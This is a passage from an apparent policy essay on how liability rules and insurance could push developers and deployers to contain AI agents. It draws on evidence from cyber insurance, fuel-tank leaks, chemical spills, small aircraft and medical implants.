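An insurer that covers an agent's accidents gains from preventing them. Trout lists several ways insurers can influence customers, including conditions on coverage, lower premiums for safer customers, deductibles (the part of each loss that the customer pays) and continuing checks. An insurer can also refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms.

An insurer could refuse to cover the medicine agent unless its permissions let it reorder prescribed medicines but not change their strength. Before issuing the policy, the insurer could test how the agent responds to false prescriptions. Afterwards, it could ask for monthly figures on the number of alerts and how long staff took to answer them. The threat of refusing a claim because someone had switched off the monitor would be a strong deterrent, but a refusal could leave the patient without compensation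 if the developer couldn't pay.

Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably will not work without liability. A developer that is not liable for harm to outsiders has little reason to buy insurance, let alone accept an insurer's restrictions on its agents.

### Why cyber insurance did little to improve security

Cyber insurance grew out of liability. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was breached. People began to sue, and insurers offered to cover the cost. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security was asking experts how to expand the market. It hoped that insurers would identify the best precautions and reward companies that adopted them, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

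The market grew, but insurers mostly did not play this role. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives several reasons. Companies did not have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data, so insurers could not tell how often those other incidents happened. Attackers also kept changing their methods, and insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

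Insurers could not easily judge a customer's security either. Most relied on long questionnaires. An insurer might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but not learn of an old account where it was switched off. Inspecting the company's systems would have been expensive and might have driven the customer to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security usually paid about the same as before.

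The secrecy around breach investigations made this worse. Insurers' claims files often did not show which precautions had been in place, because the lawyers did not want that recorded. Insurers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they accepted this because they would also have to pay if a damaging report helped the plaintiffs win. An insurer can therefore lower its costs by making harm harder to prove as well as by preventing it.

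Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have the same trouble with AI agents, because most accidents will go unreported, few insurers employ people who can audit an agent, and experts do not agree on which safeguards work best. They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and risks, as a California law on frontier AI now partly does. They make an exception for harms that are visible and frequent, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

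### When insurers do reduce harm

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can reduce harm when their customers would otherwise take too little care. He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but did the research before joining it and without its funding.

Insurance by itself makes a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. The insurer's efforts may outweigh this effect, most likely where the company's incentives to be careful were already weak, for instance because it could not pay for a disaster, was racing competitors, or was overconfident. Trout finds all of these conditions in frontier AI.

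Safety research is another example. A developer that pays for a better way to monitor agents bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors. An insurer that covers most of the industry would get much more of that benefit through lower claims.

Trout also thinks the recent history of cyber insurance is more encouraging. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, often with help from cloud companies, and they have agreed on some precautions to require, including multi-factor authentication. AI systems may be easier to check in one respect, because an insurer can test them cheaply by attacking them. This seems especially true of an agent with a short list of permissions and a readable log. But the test results may soon be out of date if the developer updates the agent every few weeks.

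Trout argues that even crude premiums can help, because they rise with the amount of risky activity. Without insurance, the strictly liable warehouse company with $700,000 in assets used its agent for any batch worth more than $22,000, although each batch cost society $28,000. Suppose the law requires the company to carry $1,000,000 of insurance, and its insurer insists on narrow permissions but charges $20,000 a batch with or without monitoring. The company still has no financial reason to install monitoring, but it now pays the full $28,000 a batch, so it stops using the agent for batches worth less than that.

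Trout agrees with the skeptics that some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the customer, and he too supports California's reporting law. He would add strict liability for catastrophes, so that insurers would focus more on the danger itself and less on disputing blame. He would also encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Otherwise, a wealthy developer might insure itself through a subsidiary, which would have little independence to demand stricter controls.

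### Exclusions in ordinary business insurance

In 2026 many insurers prepared to stop covering AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from 1 January. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might let it refuse a claim merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI.

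Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its own. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. In July, 11 days before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

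*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most policies still do not mention AI. An AIUC report co-written by researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in such policies. AIUC sells insurance that explicitly covers AI, so it has an interest in a high figure. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

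Insurance that does not mention AI is probably the worst kind for containment. If the insurer has to pay, the company is protected from the cost of its agent's accidents, even though nobody has asked what the agent can do or who watches it. A policy that excludes AI accidents gives a company that can afford the damages a strong reason to control its agents, because it has to pay for every accident itself. That reason is much weaker for a company that would go bankrupt, and its victims cannot collect from the insurer.

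CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. If so, exclusions would reduce both careful and careless use of agents. Exclusions do not yet apply to all the harms that matter for product liability. An October 2025 analysis by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found that most kinds of business policy excluded most AI risks. Injury and physical damage from defective AI were still insurable under product liability and general liability policies, but the ISO's exclusion has since become available for general liability policies.

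### Special policies and the AIUC-1 standard

A few insurers sell cover written for AI. Munich Re and its customer agree on an error rate for a particular AI system, and the insurer pays if the system does worse. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for poor performance, invented information and breaches of regulations. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern their AI, but these may be no better than the old cyber questionnaires. AXA XL's cyber add-on covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, whose workings they cannot inspect.

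The amounts insured are small compared with what the largest developers might owe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. An insurer offering that much has limited influence over a company that can raise billions from investors, so insurance is more likely to change how smaller developers and deployers control their agents.

AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage and has written its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. The first version, published in 2025, called for limits on an agent's access and tools, logs of its actions, human review of risky outputs, a plan for failures, and repeated testing by outsiders. These measures overlap heavily with the precautions that the six cyber security agencies recommend. Trout and AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist compare their approach to the fire insurance that rewarded safer buildings in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia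 (*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*).

AIUC has a commercial interest in companies adopting the standard, and a rival could win customers by setting looser requirements, as happened in cyber insurance. To check that staff respond to alerts, the insurer could trigger a false alert at three in the morning and time how long they take to pause the agent.

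## Evidence from older industries on liability and accidents

Insurers have covered AI agents for too short a time to show whether the conditions in their policies prevent accidents. Gas stations, chemical plants and small aircraft have a much longer record. When the law on liability or insurance changed for some of them, economists could compare their accidents with those of similar businesses or machines that kept the old rule. This comparison works well only if the law changed for reasons unrelated to the accidents, rather than because accidents were already common.

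### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Most gas stations once kept their fuel in underground tanks of bare steel, which rusts. A leak can spread into drinking water and cost more to clean up than the station will ever earn. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to buy at least $1 million of insurance or join a state fund with similar cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that drew most of their money from a gasoline tax. They charged every owner the same small fee, typically $100 a tank each year, whether the tank was new or rusting. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its owners had to buy private insurance.

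In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared the three states over 14 years, using records on about 236,000 tanks. After Michigan's switch, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. They estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs.

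The likely reason is the premiums. The table gives what three insurers charged per year in 1997 for a station with three tanks.

| Tank system | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997: fiberglass tanks, double-walled pipes, automated monitoring | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| 1991: coated steel, single-walled pipes, automated monitoring | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985: bare steel with anti-corrosion equipment, manual monitoring | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
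| 1975: bare steel without that equipment, manual monitoring | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

Double walls cost at most about $3,000 extra when an owner replaced a tank, and they could save the owner more than $5,300 in private insurance premiums over 30 years, in present value. Private insurance also made it worthwhile to close an old tank sooner. Neither step would have lowered the fee an owner paid to a state fund.

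Privately insured owners had some reason to hide leaks, since one large insurer raised its premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because an owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of the insurance, and inspectors look for old leaks whenever a tank is removed. Michigan also did not switch because it expected fewer leaks, as analysts had forecast more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998. The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its system, so anything else that happened only in Michigan could explain part of the fall. It also compares private insurance with funds that charged almost nothing for risk. Uninsured owners with enough money to pay for their own leaks might have been more careful still.

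Few station owners had that much money. Fuel leaks are the kind of case in which Trout expects insurers to help most, because owners often cannot pay and many victims are outsiders. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, similarly find that insurance can produce efficient care where small companies escape fines through bankruptcy and ignore risk-management rules.

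Tank insurers could set prices using a few features that predicted losses, namely the tank's age, material and walls, but cyber insurers had no such list. The nearest equivalents for an agent are its permissions, its sandbox and any spending limit, all of which an insurer can check without visiting the company. Maintenance was harder for tank insurers to observe, so they gave owners a financial incentive to hire particular outside firms to do it. Insurers of agents could similarly offer a discount to deployers that hire an approved monitoring company.

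### Strict liability and toxic spills

Michigan changed who insured the harm but not who was liable for it, so research on hazardous chemicals is more relevant to the choice between strict liability and negligence. By 1987, 27 US states had made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites not on the federal priority list, and by 1995 the number had risen to 40. The other states relied on negligence.

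In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) compared the number of people injured in chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995. After allowing for the amount of industry, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as states with negligence rules. Allowing for lasting differences between states narrowed the gap to about 40%.

The explanation seems to be that states with many spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore predicted each state's law from its earlier spills, industries and politics, and tested whether the predicted law was associated with injuries. They estimated by this method that strict liability cuts injuries by about half. In a simpler check limited to states that already had strict liability, they found a decline of about 10% over five years.

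This result deserves caution because it reverses when the method changes. The correction assumes that earlier spills affect later injuries only by changing the law, but a state with many old plants will have spills under any law. This flaw would probably hide a benefit of strict liability rather than create a false one. Even so, the study is much weaker evidence that strict liability reduces harm than the figure of one half suggests.

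Its finding about small companies matters more for AI agents. In states with negligence rules, 1% more large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. In states with strict liability, the number of large plants made no difference, but 1% more small plants, with 20 employees or fewer, was associated with 1.24% more injuries. Alberini and Austin suspect that large companies had passed dangerous work to small ones with few assets to lose. They give an earlier example from 1973, when Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and both companies illegally discharged the pesticide into the James River. The federal government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32.

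State totals cannot show whether many companies did the same. In a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Austin and Alberini (2001) add that the number of small companies had not necessarily grown, so existing ones may have taken on riskier processes. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin (1998) found that small companies caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability, but that the liability rule made no detectable difference for halogenated solvents.

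An AI developer could likewise try to avoid liability by licensing its model to a start-up with few assets, which would sell agents for dangerous work in the developer's place. The European directive limits this tactic by making the model's developer liable too when the model itself is defective.

### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

A US Supreme Court decision provides better evidence on companies that cannot pay, because no state chose it in response to its own spills. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Court made it harder to charge a parent corporation for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. It held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly operated the polluting plant. Some federal appeals courts had held parents liable merely because they could control the subsidiary, while others already used a narrow rule.

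Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the liability rule changed with plants in regions where it did not, controlling for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution, such as waste in landfills, by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes.

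Output and employment did not change detectably. In Shavell's terms, the companies took less care but did not change their activity level. The extra pollution came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay, as the insolvency argument predicts. It also came from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile.

This is fairly strong evidence that companies take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. However, it concerns waste that plants chose to release, and accidents may respond differently to liability. The plants cut back on modifying equipment but not on changes to operating practices, such as better record-keeping. An AI company protected from liability might similarly keep logs but spend less on the sandbox.

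The later *Apex Oil* ruling (2008) worked in the opposite direction by making it harder for companies to shed some cleanup duties in bankruptcy, which left less for their lenders. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), loans to the affected companies became more expensive and pollution fell. Lenders to AI companies might start asking about containment if an agent's victims had to be paid first.

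### Small aircraft and the care that owners take

Aircraft makers in the United States could once face lawsuits over planes they had built half a century earlier. In 1994, Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft that were more than 18 years old. The limit applied immediately to about two thirds of the fleet, and to younger aircraft as they turned 18.

Manufacturers could not alter planes they had built in the 1970s in response to the law, so any change in accidents had to come from how owners and pilots behaved. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used a sample of 20,000 aircraft to compare those whose owners could still sue the manufacturer with those whose owners could not, allowing for age and model. The chance of an accident fell by about 11% when owners could no longer sue. The published version put the fall at 13.6%, according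 to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. Aircraft that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same fall. A test that moved the law's date to 1987 found no effect, which suggests that the real law caused the change. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft put the fall at about 15%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

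Owners retired some old planes, and night flying in the affected models, already rare, fell by about two thirds. To measure pilots' precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since those can happen to both careful and careless pilots. After the law changed, the pilots in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

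It is less clear how many lives this saved. The 2008 version found a fall only in minor accidents and called its own estimate too large to trust. The published version also found a decline in major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

A deployer is like the owner of an old plane because it decides when to use the agent and what the agent can reach. If the developer had to pay for every file the agent deleted, the deployer would have less reason to make backups. Pilots took more care after losing their right to sue, even though their lives were already at risk. A deployer risks much less, so money may influence it more.

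However, Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying their result too widely, because aviation is strictly regulated and aircraft owners have plenty of safety information. Many people who install an agent do not know which permissions are dangerous. An agent's developer can also keep improving a version that is already in use, which an aircraft maker could rarely do. A law that ended liability for old versions of an agent would remove one of the developer's reasons to repair them.

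Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes more expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to this increase. The fleet grew older, and the paper estimates that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability probably did not cause the whole fall, because the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates.

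In the warehouse example, a company found its agent too expensive and went back to human operators, which made the neighbors safer. The aircraft market shows that people may instead choose something less safe. If liability raised the price of commercial agents, some users would keep an outdated version or install free software such as OpenClaw.

### Suppliers that withdraw and designs that improve

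A supplier can also respond to liability by leaving the market. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek the polymer for the implants and had far more money. Other large suppliers then began refusing to sell materials to the makers of any kind of implant, including heart valves and pacemakers.

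Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used patents to measure how the lawsuits over jaw and breast implants affected innovation in other implants. They excluded those two products and compared the remaining implants with medical devices that stay outside the body. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for those devices after 1990. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy from other suppliers. The polymer companies' own inventions did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries prevented.

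They name artificial intelligence as a field where the same thing could happen, since start-ups are very important there and the harms are hard to predict. A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of agent builders has some of DuPont's reasons to worry. It might refuse to allow its model in agents that control hospital pumps, because the revenue would be small and one lawsuit could be huge. That would prevent injuries from such agents but also deny patients their benefits. Unlike DuPont, a model developer can often monitor how customers use its product, so it could instead require strict permissions and charge for the risk.

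Congress dealt with the shortage of implant materials in 1998 by exempting suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered four or five years later. The same exemption would make less sense for suppliers of AI models, because a model, unlike the polymer in an implant, largely determines how the finished product behaves.

Lawsuits against the maker of a defective device seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device in the same product category. Its competitors in that category also slowed down, but less. Other categories were unaffected, and applications for new devices recovered soon after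 the lawsuits ended.

Part of the delay may come from legal advice not to create evidence against the old design. But the companies did not patent less during the lawsuits, and more of their patents concerned safety. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were less often associated with deaths and injuries.

Earlier work that Galasso and Luo review also casts doubt on the idea that liability generally discourages invention. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large US companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, though this may be because inventive industries are riskier. Galasso and Luo's earlier study avoids this problem by looking at changes in the law. When states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, companies there patented fewer medical devices, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

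If deployers are liable for what their agents do, they will pay more for monitoring software that can pause an agent or undo its actions, and developers will have more reason to invent it.

### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Even if liability makes products somewhat safer, lawsuits are expensive. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that the costs of product liability probably outweigh its benefits for many widely sold products. They considered the benefits limited because manufacturers already fear losing customers, regulators already set safety standards, and many victims already have health or disability insurance. By their rough estimate, for every dollar victims receive, another dollar goes to lawyers and administration.

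The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied to Polinsky and Shavell the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought that Polinsky and Shavell trusted markets and regulators too much and demanded too much statistical proof that lawsuits prevent accidents. Their other argument, which does not depend on accident figures, was that the law also gives an injured person a way to hold the responsible company to account.

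The warehouse example shows why the disagreement over deterrence is hard to settle. With strict liability and monitoring, each batch cost society $25,000, including $5,000 of expected harm. If each dollar of compensation adds a dollar in legal costs, the total rises to $30,000, still far below the $50,000 cost of an uncontrolled agent. But if a regulator or worried customers had already persuaded the company to narrow the agent's permissions, at a total cost of $28,000, adding strict liability would make society $2,000 worse off, even though it would prevent accidents. Whether liability is worthwhile depends on how careful companies would be without it.

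Market pressure and regulation would probably not make developers very careful about agents that harm strangers. Strangers are not customers the developer can lose, and no American regulator has the power to recall a dangerous general-purpose agent. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is more convincing when the victim is a business that chose the agent, knew its record and could have bought another.

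### How far the findings apply to agents

The best of these studies find moderate effects: 5% to 9% more pollution, 11% to 14% fewer aircraft accidents, and a little over 20% fewer leaks. They also cover industries where researchers could observe things that are often hidden or changing when an AI agent causes harm.

| Condition | Older industries | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can count the accidents | Crashes are hard to hide, and inspectors find leaks when tanks come out | A wiped disk is obvious, but a copied customer list may not be |
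| Victims can trace the cause | Leaked fuel stays in the soil under the station | The only evidence may be a log that the developer or deployer controls |
| The defendant can pay | Many small polluters and gas stations could not | Large developers can pay for ordinary accidents, but many start-ups and deployers cannot |
| The technology is stable | Tanks and aircraft stay in use for decades | A developer may change an agent every few weeks |

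The fuel-tank result depends most on counting accidents, because insurers could not have priced coverage for an old steel tank correctly without knowing how often such tanks leaked. When nobody reports agents' accidents, insurers are closer to the position of the early cyber insurers. Information about accidents also affects whether victims sue. For 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration collected some reports of medical device problems in a database closed to the public. Galasso and Luo used it to show that public information about a device's problems significantly affects the likelihood of lawsuits. Hidden incidents with agents would presumably lead to fewer lawsuits too.

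If victims cannot trace the cause, there is little reason to expect developers to respond to strict liability as chemical companies may have done. The aircraft result applies better in this situation. Aircraft owners became more careful because they knew they would bear the loss themselves. A business that cannot prove which agent damaged its files also bears its own loss, so it has good reason to keep backups and restrict agents' access. People who never learn that an agent has harmed them cannot protect themselves in this way.

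The findings on insolvency come from companies that could not pay, so they apply without adjustment to a start-up that runs agents in warehouses and to a developer's subsidiary that holds few assets. They probably also apply to the largest developers when the harm is catastrophic, as in the $200 billion example.

Rapid change also undermines the insurance result, because tests of an agent soon go out of date, whereas a double-walled tank earned its owner a discount for 30 years. Insurers would do better to reward controls that stay in place when the model changes, such as a sandbox, a spending limit or an approval step that the agent cannot switch off. The long pause in new medical devices during lawsuits is unlikely to recur with agents, because a developer that released nothing new for seven years would lose its customers. The shift towards safer designs could happen faster than it did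 with devices, since a developer can send a new safeguard to every user in a day, while replacing an old implant requires surgery.
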